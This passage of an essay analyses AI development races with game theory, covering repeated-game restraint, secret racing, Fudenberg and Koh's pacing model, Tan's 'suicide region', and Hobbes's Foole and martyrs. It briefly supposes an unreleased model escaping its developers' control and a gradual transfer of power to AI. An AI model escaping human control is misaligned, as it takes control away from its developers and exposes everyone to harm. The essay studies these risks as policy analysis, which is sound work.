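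AI developers do not know when a decisive system will arrive, so they have no last round to reason back from, but the rivalry may end suddenly. Abraham and colleagues extend RAND's model to allow for this. In each round, the two countries choose between restraint and racing. With probability p, nobody develops AGI and they play another round. Otherwise, one of them develops it, both receive the payoffs of the one-shot game, and the rivalry ends.

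Until then, each country receives an interim return from AI that falls short of AGI. Both get C if both hold back and D if both race. If only one races, it gets F and the other gets E. Let G be the racing gain, (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 with the usual numbers. With a grim trigger, Abraham and colleagues' condition for restraint can be written as

c + (C − D) × p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)G + p(F − D).

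The right side is what a country gains by cheating in the one round when it races alone. It may win AGI in that round, and if not, it may earn more in the meantime. The left side is what it loses by starting a race, namely the shared cost c and any difference in interim returns over the p/(1 − p) further rounds the countries can expect.

If the interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, the condition becomes 1 > 2(1 − p), so p must be above one half. Restraint can last if AGI is more likely than not to stay out of reach in each round.

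In practice, a round is the time a country needs to notice a breach and respond. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in any year. The chance that it does not arrive is 70% over one year and 49% over two. Countries could restrain each other if they could detect cheating and respond within a year, but not if they took two.

Interim returns can easily overturn this result because they accumulate over the rounds. If p is 0.8, the countries can expect four more rounds before AGI arrives. Suppose racing brings an extra 0.2 per round, whether or not the other side races. The left side of the condition then falls from 1 to 0.2, below the 0.4 on the right, so restraint fails. Abraham and colleagues conclude that stable cooperation is possible when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and C is above D. Companies may find the second condition hard to meet, because they sell each new system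 as soon as it is ready. For them, C would be above D only if the cost of racing, or the price competition that comes with it, used up the extra revenue.

The Foole also considers a decisive prize, a breach that brings so large a benefit that the cheat can afterwards ignore the power of other men. His example is seizing a kingdom. Hobbes answers that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that if he does, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way. The first answer may not hold in an AI race, because a country that is ahead may have quite good odds of winning. The second has little force against a decisive lead, because nobody else would be strong enough to follow the example. Hobbes's threat of exclusion works on people who need allies, so it could deter a developer that still relied on others for chips, electricity or money, but not one that had already won.

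### Cheating in secret

A rival can retaliate only if it finds out. Suppose a country that races secretly for one round has a probability q of being caught. It gains 1 for certain and loses 1 in every later round if its rival catches it, so secret racing doesn't pay if q × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1. This means that

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

If the rival catches every breach, the next round must again weigh at least 50% as much as the present one. That minimum rises to 67% if the rival catches half of the breaches, and to 91% if it catches one in ten.

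Vanderschraaf considers the extreme case of an "Invisible Foole", who owns the ring of invisibility from Plato's *Republic*, and suggests two ways to deter him. A community could forgive people who cheat openly but never those who are found to have cheated in secret, which the Foole would have to fear because his ring might one day fail. The community could also punish him without identifying him. If people who have been cheated by a stranger sometimes stop cooperating with everybody, distrust spreads and the cheat eventually loses the cooperation he was exploiting. Vanderschraaf concedes that nobody can assume people will follow such harsh rules.

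The second kind of deterrence might affect AI developers. If evidence of a secret project emerged and nobody could tell whose it was, all the developers would have less reason to hold back. The project's owner would then lose the advantage of racing against restrained rivals. But this would also punish the honest developers and start the race they were trying to avoid.

Even without secrecy, people need reliable records to know whom to punish. Vanderschraaf describes a computer simulation in which people exchanged lists of known cheats, and those who cooperated with the honest did better than the cheats. When he allowed cheats to add their victims' names to the lists, the cheats did better. He points to credit bureaus as a solution. Lenders share records of who has repaid, so a borrower who defaults on one lender has trouble borrowing from the rest. An inspectorate that the United States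 and China both trusted could keep such records for an AI agreement, even with no power to punish anyone.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

A game played in rounds is a crude model of the AI race, because firms can change speed at any time and safety research advances alongside their systems. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh account for both and study when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

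Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is danger only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold. A disaster can then strike at any moment, and the risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because a system already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

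A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so when both firms advance together, their profits grow in proportion to α − β. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger by the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make joint racing worth the same as it is under the actual risk when both firms start at the safety threshold.

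The outcome depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs. The second column uses values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples (α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5). "Pacing" means that the rivals advance together, at the same speed as safety.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Is racing everywhere an equilibrium? | Can firms level at the threshold pace forever? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
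| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that two firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms prefer racing together, as in Deadlock. The race may still be bad for others, because Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profits. They note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they cared about the wider harm.

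The upper cutoff is higher because it applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever it does. If this firm slows down, it gives up growth at the full rate α without the benefit of a slower rival, so it will do so only if the danger is greater than that loss. Between the cutoffs, each firm will pace if the other paces and race if the other races, so they need to trust each other to pace. With a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, two level firms each get 0.4 per unit of initial profit if both pace and about 0.345 if both race. Both firms would rather pace together, but neither can bring that about alone.

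Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.45 above the threshold. With g = 0.5, the firms can only race. If g rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research makes racing less dangerous, but it also reduces the growth a firm gives up by staying safe, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the second effect is at least as strong. More patient firms are also more willing to pace if the risk grows as the race goes on, because they give more weight to later dangers.

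### A leader who waits

In the cooperative equilibrium, when one firm is ahead, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader slows to the pace of safety, or stops if it is already above the threshold. Once they are level and safe, they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a leader at the safety threshold and a follower slightly behind. By their formulas, the leader's payoff is about 0.370 if it slows down and the follower stops racing after catching up. Its payoff is 0.340 if it slows down and the follower keeps racing, and 0.345 if it races from the start. The leader will therefore give up its lead if it expects the follower to stop racing once they are level. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a leader pauses when its lead is big enough that it would probably still win.

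This agreement allows the follower to go at full speed while the leader waits. If the follower slowed down too, the leader would have to wait longer and would have less reason to wait at all. An outside observer could easily mistake this arrangement for a race in which the leader had given up. The leader could make the same mistake, because a follower that plans to stop at parity looks just like one that plans to keep going.

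The arrangement also has to start early enough. If the leader is already far above the safety threshold, it would lose so much growth and face so much danger while waiting that it keeps racing forever. Two firms could therefore have been willing to pace a few years ago but be unwilling now, even if their goals haven't changed.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger depends only on the leading firm, so a second racer adds nothing to it. RAND's model includes the same doubtful assumption. This assumption helps make retaliation believable, because a firm that joins a race already under way does not increase the danger to itself.

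### Capability that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new systems internally before releasing them, so rivals may not know how far a company has progressed. In a second version of the model, a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys its system, after a fixed lag. A firm that cheats by racing can build a lead before its rival notices. The rival then races too but can't catch up, and the cheater earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

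The lag matters most between the two cutoffs. Pacing cannot last below the lower one, however short the lag, and can last above the upper one, however long the lag. In between, when retaliation holds the firms back, they can pace only if the lag is below a certain limit. With the example's values, lowering the constant hazard from 0.9 to 0.7 cuts that limit to about a third of its length, so firms that see less danger need to see each other's progress sooner.

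Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In the earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, knowledge of competitors' progress did harm, probably because competitors there decide only once and cannot use what they learn to respond to a breach.

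The version with a lag assumes that a system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its owner deploys it. Both assumptions are doubtful. A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which makes secret racing more attractive. An unreleased model could also escape its developers' control, exposing rivals to the danger before they knew that anyone was racing.

### Too many equilibria

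Vanderschraaf, following Skyrms, points out that repeated play shows only that keeping covenants can be rational, while Hobbes wanted to show the Foole that breaking them is never rational. The Foole should cheat if everyone else cheats, or if everyone else cooperates no matter what he does, since in the second case nobody will punish him. Hobbes's reply works only if other people reward cooperation and punish cheating, and Hobbes doesn't explain why they would.

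Results known as folk theorems show that when players give the future enough weight, a repeated prisoner's dilemma has a range of equilibria, from constant cheating to full cooperation. In some, one player regularly exploits another, who puts up with it because resisting would be worse. For example, the United States and China could settle into an arrangement where one raced every fourth year and the other always held back. Suppose a year of racing alone is worth 7, mutual restraint 6, mutual racing 5, and holding back alone 3. The country that always held back would average 5.25 a year and its rival 6.25. If breaking the arrangement meant that both would race forever, the exploited country would keep to it as long as it valued each year at least about 90% as much as the one before.

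Some forms of cooperation would also be bad for everyone outside the agreement. For certain values in the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing ahead of safety, and both earn higher profits than they would by pacing. Each tolerates the other's risky turn because its own will come. A government that saw the firms keeping an agreement might conclude that the race was under control, even though they were regularly exposing everyone else to a disaster that they counted only as lost profit.

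## Do rivals race because they are shortsighted or mistaken?

If repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile without a sovereign, Hobbes has to explain why people in the state of nature fight anyway. One answer is that many of them don't look far enough ahead.

The philosopher Jean Hampton gave this answer in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), after considering two others. *La interpretación de Jean Hampton del conflicto en el estado de naturaleza* (Plata Pineda, 2016) describes all three. On the passions account, people fight because they want glory, and this desire distorts their judgement and keeps them from following the laws of nature. Hampton doubts that glory could cause as much conflict as Hobbes needs. On the rationality account, people who want to survive fight because they compete and distrust each other, and they are not mistaken to do so. Hampton objects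 that such people would expect to deal with each other many times, so it would be rational for them to keep their agreements, and they would not need a sovereign. She also asks how reasoning could get people out of a war if it had led them into it.

Hampton considers two ways to repair the rationality account. The first is that a few mad people make everyone else attack in self-defence, but then it is hard to see how the mad people could later agree to live in peace. The second is that people cheat because their dealings must end at some point, but Hampton replies that nobody knows how many dealings they will have.

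On her own shortsightedness account, cooperation would benefit people over time, but many fail to see this or give it too little weight. Zenzinger, in *Critical Notice*, separates the two failings. "Cognitively short-sighted" people do not realise that they will meet again, or cannot work out what future cooperation is worth. "Affectively short-sighted" people realise it but care little about anything so distant. Both groups treat each encounter as if it were the only one, but only the first is clearly mistaken, since someone who cares little about next year may still be calculating correctly.

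Hobbes often describes people as shortsighted. At the end of chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, he writes that everyone has "notable multiplying glasses", their passions and self-love, which make every small payment look like a great grievance. They lack the "prospective glasses", or telescopes, of moral and civil science, which would let them see the distant miseries that the payments prevent. But he is talking about subjects who resent their taxes, so the passage is weak evidence about what causes war where there is no government. Hampton quotes a more relevant passage from *De Cive*, where Hobbes says that most people's desire for present profit makes them bad at observing the laws of nature, even when they acknowledge them.

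### Does war depend on fools?

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, however, Hobbes calls striking first reasonable. Schaefer and Sohn object that on Hampton's account, violence breaks out only when foolish players are involved. Hobbes never seems to claim this, they say. Eggers also denies that the war Hobbes describes depends on irrationality. He points out that people's equal hope of getting what they want is realistic, since each could defeat the other.

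Hampton's best reply is that most people who fight need not be fools. She writes that those who understand the benefits of cooperation are "legitimately fearful" that others do not, and that this fear can make even a farsighted person treat each encounter as the only one. Striking first is then reasonable, so two farsighted people may fight each other. Glory adds to the fear, because anyone who suspects that a neighbour is vain enough to overestimate his own strength has reason to expect an attack.

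How well this reply works depends on how much a player loses by trusting the wrong person. With repeated payoffs of 7, 6, 5 and 3, a player who gave each round 90% of the weight of the one before needed to be only 20% sure that the other could be trusted, so most people would have to be shortsighted before the farsighted gave up cooperating. But if S were −27 instead of 3, the farsighted would need to be 80% sure. (These numbers and those below are illustrative, not estimates.) Hampton's reply therefore works best where a single betrayal can be ruinous, as it can be in Hobbes's state of nature or in a race for a decisive lead.

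Zenzinger raises another problem for Hampton. Shortsighted people cannot bargain patiently over who should rule, so the farsighted would have to set up a sovereign and force the others to obey. They would need to be numerous, but if they were numerous and could recognise each other, they could cooperate without a sovereign. In one of his examples, farsighted people recognise each other 70% of the time, and by his formula they fight only if they make up less than about 42% of the population. The formula counts some people twice, and correcting it lowers the figure to about 36%, which makes the problem worse.

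Eggers thinks Hobbes can ignore such problems because Hobbes wants to persuade people who already have a government to obey it, not to explain how anyone leaves the state of nature. The American and Chinese governments have no ruler above them, so for them these problems are practical.

### Mistakes about the danger

A government might race because it gives too little weight to later harm. Suppose the shared catastrophe cost c in RAND's model is 3 but arrives four years after the prize, and the government gives each year 90% of the weight of the year before. It then treats c as just under 2, which is less than the racing gain, so it sees an assurance game as a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm and the prize arrived together, discounting would shrink both equally and the game would not change. Shortsightedness therefore better explains why a government would neglect slow harms, such as a gradual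 transfer of power to AI, than why it would risk an immediate loss of control.

Direct evidence of this error is hard to find. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, notes that safety researchers resigned from leading AI laboratories in 2024 because they thought the laboratories were putting release schedules ahead of safety. But a company that feared its rivals could do that without being shortsighted. Tan also reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophic failure at about 20%, whereas the median researcher in a large survey gave 5% for outcomes as bad as extinction. Overlooking the danger does not seem to be the reason Amodei and Musk are racing.

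A developer may instead overrate its own safety. If everyone would lose D in a catastrophe, a developer that thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's has an extra reason to finish first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it equals D multiplied by the difference between the developer's estimates of the two systems' probabilities of being safe. If D is 200 and the estimates are 90% and 80%, the premium is 20. If the developer learned that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, the premium would rise to 40, so greater fear of AI would make it more eager to race.

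Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, each of whom has presented his company as a safeguard against worse alternatives. Because these statements are also good advertising, they are weak evidence of what the three men believe. But if two rivals each believe they are safer than the other, at least one is wrong. It may be hard to establish which, because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

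### Mistakes about the rival

According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, later came to believe that the project had lacked caution largely because of inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. DeepSeek's R1 model caused similar alarm about a rival's progress in January 2025. People called it a "Sputnik moment" for AI, and American technology shares fell sharply. Later analysis suggested that R1's performance was predictable from existing trends, and people still dispute whether DeepSeek reported its training cost accurately. A rival's success can therefore come as a surprise even if the rival has not sped up.

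A government can also know how far its rival has got but misread what the rival wants. Suppose both governments have the payoffs of the assurance game, but each thinks the other has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Each expects the other to race, so both race, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. A government that mistakes its own payoffs for those of a prisoner's dilemma may never discover its mistake either. It has no reason to ask for inspections, because it thinks it would race whatever they found.

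Katzke and Futerman think that people who favour racing misjudge its value to their own side. They doubt that a lead would leave time for safety work, as those people often say it would. They argue that China would refrain from attacking an American project only if China itself had a good chance of winning, and a race that close would leave no time to spare. They also cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. If this is right, T is lower than it looks, and perhaps lower than R. But a war game mainly reflects what its players and designers find plausible, and nobody can observe a government's payoffs directly.

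### The effects of race talk

Calling the competition a race may encourage both kinds of mistake about a rival. Suppose China is 70% sure that the United States will hold back, slightly more than the two-thirds it needs to hold back itself in the assurance game. American leaders then announce that they must win. Leaders who meant to hold back might say this too, because it attracts votes and funding. If 60% of governments that would hold back talk this way, and 90% of governments that would race do, China's confidence falls to 61%, which is below its threshold, so it races. The announcement is weak evidence that the United States will race, but it changes China's choice because China was already close to its threshold.

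Leaders who talk about a race can also change their own payoffs. Voters who have heard for years that second place would be a disaster may punish a leader who holds back alone. If that punishment lowers S, the payoff for holding back alone, from 1 to −1, a leader must be more than 80% confident that the rival will also hold back, up from 67%, for restraint to be the better choice.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that leaders who falsely believe they are in an arms race, or who think the race is closer than it is, may take risks that make a catastrophe more likely. Rendall and colleagues add that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the dangers publicly. That would also make mistaken beliefs about the race harder to discover. These effects are plausible, but the main evidence for them comes from the atomic bomb, and the effects of talking about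 a race are hard to separate from those of the rivalry that prompts such talk.

### When better information makes a race more dangerous

Correcting a mistake about a rival's progress does not always make a race safer. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed this in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), an early model of an AI race. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model, chance determines each developer's capability, and each developer can give up safety to improve its odds of winning. The less safety the winner has kept, the more likely a disaster is. The 2016 paper compares races in which developers know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

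Suppose two developers are each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, and that losing is as bad for them as disaster. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. A developer's speed is its capability minus its safety level. If neither developer knows its own capability or its rival's, each does best to choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, because with any more safety it could lose to a laggard that chose none. The average lead is one-third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. But the lead is above 0.5 a quarter of the time, and in those cases the race is safer when capabilities are public.

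*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) focuses on these two opposing effects. Revealing capabilities may help when states discover they are far apart, because they then compete less, but it may do harm when they discover they are close, because they then have reason to compete harder. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

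Hostility also matters. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a country that is behind waits to use a dangerous technology until it catches up, as long as the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the country is fairly weak. This restraint depends partly on what the rivals want, and more accurate estimates of each other's progress would not change that.

### Racing without a mistake

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* suggests that competitors may neglect safety because competition changes the value of taking a risk, not only because they underestimate the risk. Tan models an extreme case using real options theory, which studies when to make an investment that cannot be undone. Great uncertainty is normally a reason to wait, but in Tan's model two well-informed countries still deploy AGI too early.

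The first country to deploy pays a cost I. If its system is safe, it gets a prize worth V and its rival gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, both countries lose D. The probability that it is safe, π, rises with the time they spend on safety research. A country that deploys first can expect

πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and a country whose rival deploys first can expect −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Deploying first is better than coming second if V is above I/π. But it is better than nobody deploying only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A country there would rather deploy than let its rival do so, although it expects to lose by deploying.

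With π = 0.8, I = 8 and D = 200, the suicide region runs from V = 10 to V = 60. The table shows the payoffs for values of V below, inside and above this region, assuming that each country gets 0 if neither deploys and that both are equally likely to deploy first if both race.

| Prize (V) | T | R | P | S | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | −44 | 0 | −42 | −40 | Restraint dominant |
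| 30 | −24 | 0 | −32 | −40 | Assurance game |
| 70 | 8 | 0 | −16 | −40 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Tan concludes that the size of the catastrophe deters nobody, and that even a limited disaster that served as a warning would probably not slow the race. This is right for a country that is sure its rival is about to deploy. But when V is 30, a country that is sure its rival will wait should wait too, since its payoff will then be 0 rather than −24. It should wait even if it thinks there is only a 25% chance that its rival will, and if a warning convinced both countries that D was 400, an 11% chance would be enough. A warning could therefore help countries that had some way to reassure each other.

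When V is 70, better information does not help. Each country deploys even if it is certain that its rival will wait, because deploying then gives it 8 and waiting gives it 0. Neither has to be mistaken about the danger, its rival's progress or the game it is playing. Their interests conflict, and only a change in the payoffs would stop them.

Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage. His formula for the minimum liability gives zero when the loser gets no share of the prize. That cannot be right, because the suicide region exists when there is no liability. By his two thresholds, eliminating the region would take a liability as large as D, in addition to the loss everyone shares. With V = 70, this would lower T to −32 and turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But no company could pay for a catastrophe of that size, and nobody might survive to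 collect the money, so Tan suggests that developers post collateral in advance. He also suggests sharing the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 45% of it to eliminate the suicide region.

Companies may have a further conflict of interest with everyone else. Suppose V is 30 and a company counts only its own losses from a catastrophe, which it puts at 50. It then expects to gain 6 by deploying alone, however much other people would lose. It could estimate their losses accurately and still deploy, unless it cared about those people or someone made it pay.

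## What if some competitors care about a cause more than survival?

Any of the players described so far would stop racing if the penalty were large enough. Religious martyrs are different, since they would rather die than betray their faith. In *Ideals as Interests in Hobbes's Leviathan*, S. A. Lloyd (1992) argues that Hobbes saw people like this as a main cause of disorder. She calls an interest that someone would risk death for a "transcendent interest", and she thinks Hobbes never believed that force alone could keep the peace.

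### Why threats are not enough

Lloyd told Richard Marshall, in *Decriminalising Hobbes*, that she could not believe Hobbes had overlooked the limits of coercion. If people think they will lose eternal life by obeying the king, no earthly punishment is bad enough to make them obey. A sovereign also needs other people to carry out the threats. Hobbes considers whether an army could enforce the law on people who do not know their duty, and asks "what shall force the army?"

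According to Venezia's *Lloyd's Orthodoxy*, Lloyd finds four kinds of interest in Hobbes: staying alive and living comfortably, acting morally, doing one's duty to God, and being saved. Any of the last three can be transcendent. In *Behemoth*, his history of the English Civil War, Hobbes blames ambitious sect leaders who taught ordinary people false ideas of religious duty to make them rebel. On Lloyd's reading, merchants were the only major group behind the collapse who acted from ordinary self-interest, and they miscalculated.

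Some threats can still deter a person who has a transcendent interest. Lloyd retells Hobbes's story of a town where young women were hanging themselves, until the authorities announced that they would display the bodies naked. The threat stopped the suicides because the women valued their honour more than their lives.

### Changing what people think their duty is

Hobbes thinks threats cannot change beliefs, so he tries to change them by argument. In Marshall's interview, Lloyd describes the third part of *Leviathan* as a reinterpretation of the Bible meant to show Christians that their own scripture requires them to obey the sovereign. The fourth part exposes the disreputable origins of the opposing doctrines, so that readers don't return to them. Hobbes also wants universities to teach the next generation the correct view, preferably from *Leviathan*.

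Hobbes lets believers care about God as much as they already do, but tells them that their duty to God is to worship as the proper religious authority directs, and that this authority is the sovereign. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also reassures them that if the sovereign orders something sinful and a subject obeys without inwardly approving, the act is the sovereign's and God will not punish the subject. Believers can then obey without giving up what matters most to them.

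Hobbes may also have wanted to weaken the hopes and fears that compete with the fear of death. *Hell and Anxiety in Hobbes's Leviathan* (2011) argues that he reinterpreted hell so that people would worry about whether it existed and what it was like, instead of whether they would go there. McClure (2016) thinks Hobbes tried to make people more afraid of death than they naturally are by undermining belief in an afterlife and the desire for lasting fame. If so, Hobbes hoped to produce some of the fear of death that his argument starts from.

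### The case for starting from self-preservation

In *Religious conflict and moral consensus*, Eggers (2018) instead argues that the same religious conflict led Hobbes to start from the desire to stay alive. Hobbes's readers disagreed about God, so he needed a premise they could all accept. Eggers accepts that Hobbes also argued from scripture, but treats the appeal to self-preservation as a separate strategy that supports rules of peace without assuming that any religious or moral doctrine is true.

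Eggers points out that Hobbes repeatedly attributes this desire to everyone, at least so far as they are rational. But Lloyd notes that Hobbes does not call it irrational to care about eternal life. If someone can rationally put salvation first, they can agree with everything Hobbes says about the misery of war and still fight. Religion also takes up about half of *Leviathan*, which would be hard to explain if Hobbes thought the fear of death was enough to keep the peace.

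A more modest defence is that martyrs are rare. Cohen (2002), in *Warmongers, Martyrs, and Madmen versus the Hobbesian Laws of Nature*, cites David Boonin-Vail's view that Hobbes's argument requires only that most people, most of the time, rank their own death as the greatest evil. But Cohen notes that Boonin-Vail does not explain why the exceptions can be ignored. Christopher Morris, whom Cohen also cites, thinks a system of justice can survive a small enough number of defectors. The rarity of martyrs is less reassuring in AI, where a few people make the main decisions and may have chosen the work because of a cause.

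Venezia thinks Lloyd is closer to the standard reading than she admits. The believers she describes still weigh their reasons and obey if the reasons for obeying are stronger, and she accepts that the sovereign must enforce the law. Venezia prefers a reading in which the sovereign's command replaces people's own reasons instead of being weighed against them. If he is right about Lloyd, a game theorist can include most causes in the payoffs, like any other reason.

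### What a cause does to the payoffs

Suppose a country in the assurance game, with payoffs T = 5, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 1, believes that its cause will succeed only if it reaches AGI first. Let k be the value this belief adds to coming first. As before, a country has a 75% chance of coming first if it races alone, 50% if both make the same move, and 25% if it holds back alone, so T rises by 0.75k, R and P by 0.5k, and S by 0.25k. The last column shows how large a penalty for racing must be to make restraint dominant. These numbers and those below are illustrative, not estimates.

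| Value of the cause (k) | T | R | P | S | Trust needed for restraint | Penalty must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 67% | 2 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 7 | 4 | 1.5 | 83% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 3 | No amount is enough | 4 |
| 100 | 80 | 56 | 53 | 26 | No amount is enough | 27 |

If the cause instead made coming second worse by the same amount, the trust and penalties needed would be the same. Either way, a cause that is important but not overriding makes deterring a country harder but not impossible.

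A cause that someone values above everything else cannot be given a payoff in the table. Utility theory normally assumes the continuity axiom, which says that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. Venezia notes that, on Lloyd's account, transcendent interests violate this axiom. A martyr would not accept even a tiny risk of damnation for any amount of money, so no finite number can represent how bad damnation is to the martyr.

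A player that cares about a cause more than survival still picks the move that is best for the cause, and considers other payoffs only to break a tie. If the cause requires coming first, racing adds 25 percentage points to a country's chance of success whatever its rival does, so the country races. No fine or threat of death will stop it, but cutting off its supply of chips might. If the country then had only a 40% chance of coming first by racing while its rival held back, it would do better with joint restraint, which gives it a 50% chance. Like the threat in Hobbes's story, the cutoff works because it affects what the player cares about most.

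An absolute commitment to preventing a catastrophe has almost the opposite effect. In RAND's model, one racer creates as much danger as two, so a country that puts safety above everything should hold back if there is any chance its rival will too. It would race only if it were certain its rival was racing, because holding back would then not reduce the danger.

### Democracy, cures, successors and survival

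Several people in AI have said their work serves a cause larger than profit. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI. The coalition would then offer the technology's benefits to other countries in return for support, until even adversaries found it better to stop competing.

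A person who cares about democracy could also argue for restraint. Katzke and Futerman warned that a project to build superintelligence could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. No autocracy wins the race under a moratorium, so someone who only wants to keep autocracies from winning could accept one if it was properly verified. But someone who wants AI to spread democracy would see a moratorium as a lost opportunity.

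People who want to end disease have a different reason for speed. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would lead to preventable deaths, which he compared to murder. A cure helps people whichever country discovers it, so getting cures sooner offsets the shared cost c but doesn't make it more important to come first. If c is 3 and getting cures sooner is worth 4 to everyone, c becomes −1 and the game is Deadlock, in which both countries prefer joint racing to joint restraint.

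But a catastrophe would kill the patients too. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. Suppose AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. Even if we count only people alive today, a year's delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

Wanting to end ageing for one's own sake is a desire to survive, not a transcendent interest, but it can still be a reason to race. A leader might have a 60% chance of living long enough to benefit from slow development and an 80% chance of surviving a fast race that would end ageing. She would then improve her odds of survival by racing. The ordinary fear of death that Hobbes describes could therefore make an older leader more reckless.

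Some people hope that AI will succeed humanity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for this succession rather than resist it. Someone who thinks capable machines would be worthy heirs may not regard human extinction as a catastrophe, so the danger of racing does little to deter them. But they should still care what kind of successor a race produces. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future full of technological marvels with no conscious beings to enjoy them. A person who feared that result would want time to find out whether machines could be conscious.

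Even people who want to prevent extinction disagree about whether to race. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei all signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and all three continued to build more powerful systems. Anthropic's stated reason is that safety-minded developers need to be at the frontier to influence how AI develops. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky instead called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, writing in *Time* that year that states should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to enforce it.

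This disagreement can persist even if both sides put survival first. Suppose two countries each think that AGI built in a race has a 10% chance of causing extinction if they build it themselves and a 30% chance if their rival does, and that AGI built at the slower pace is safe. Each country estimates that the risk is 20% if both race, 22.5% if it holds back alone, 7.5% if it races alone, and zero if both hold back. Each should therefore hold back if it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to do the same. If both think the chance is lower than that, both will race, each believing that it is making extinction less likely.

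### Are the ideals sincere?

Hobbes's sect leaders were ambitious, but many of their followers believed them. An AI company could be similar, with executives who mainly want money or power and researchers who joined for the mission. A rival might be able to buy off the executives, but the executives would then have to explain the deal to their staff. Players also have an incentive to exaggerate their devotion, because others have less reason to threaten someone they think they cannot deter.

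Most of what a company does is weak evidence of its motives, because a company that needs to win for the sake of its cause will raise money, hire quickly and release products just as a greedy one would. Better evidence comes from choices where serving the cause means giving up profit. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. He did not know then that OpenAI would later let him keep them.

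Companies have faced similar choices. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019 so that most of any enormous profit would go to its nonprofit, then dropped the caps when it restructured in 2025. In a message to Anthropic's staff that *WIRED* published in July 2025, Amodei accepted that investment from Gulf states would probably enrich dictators, but argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without the money. Both companies could say they need capital to pursue their ideals, so neither decision proves that those ideals are insincere. But the same argument could justify almost any profitable choice, so outsiders should give more weight to promises that would require a company to give up its lead.

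OpenAI's 2018 charter says that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A critic could use this commitment as Hobbes used the Bible, to show people who believe in the mission that it sometimes requires them to yield. But Hobbes gave the sovereign the final say on what scripture meant, while OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough.

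### Opposed ideals and a shared danger

An American official who wants democracy to prevail and a Chinese official who wants the Communist Party to remain in power disagree about how people should be governed, but both goals require humanity to survive. Their opposed ideals make defeat worse for each of them, yet they still share an interest in human survival.

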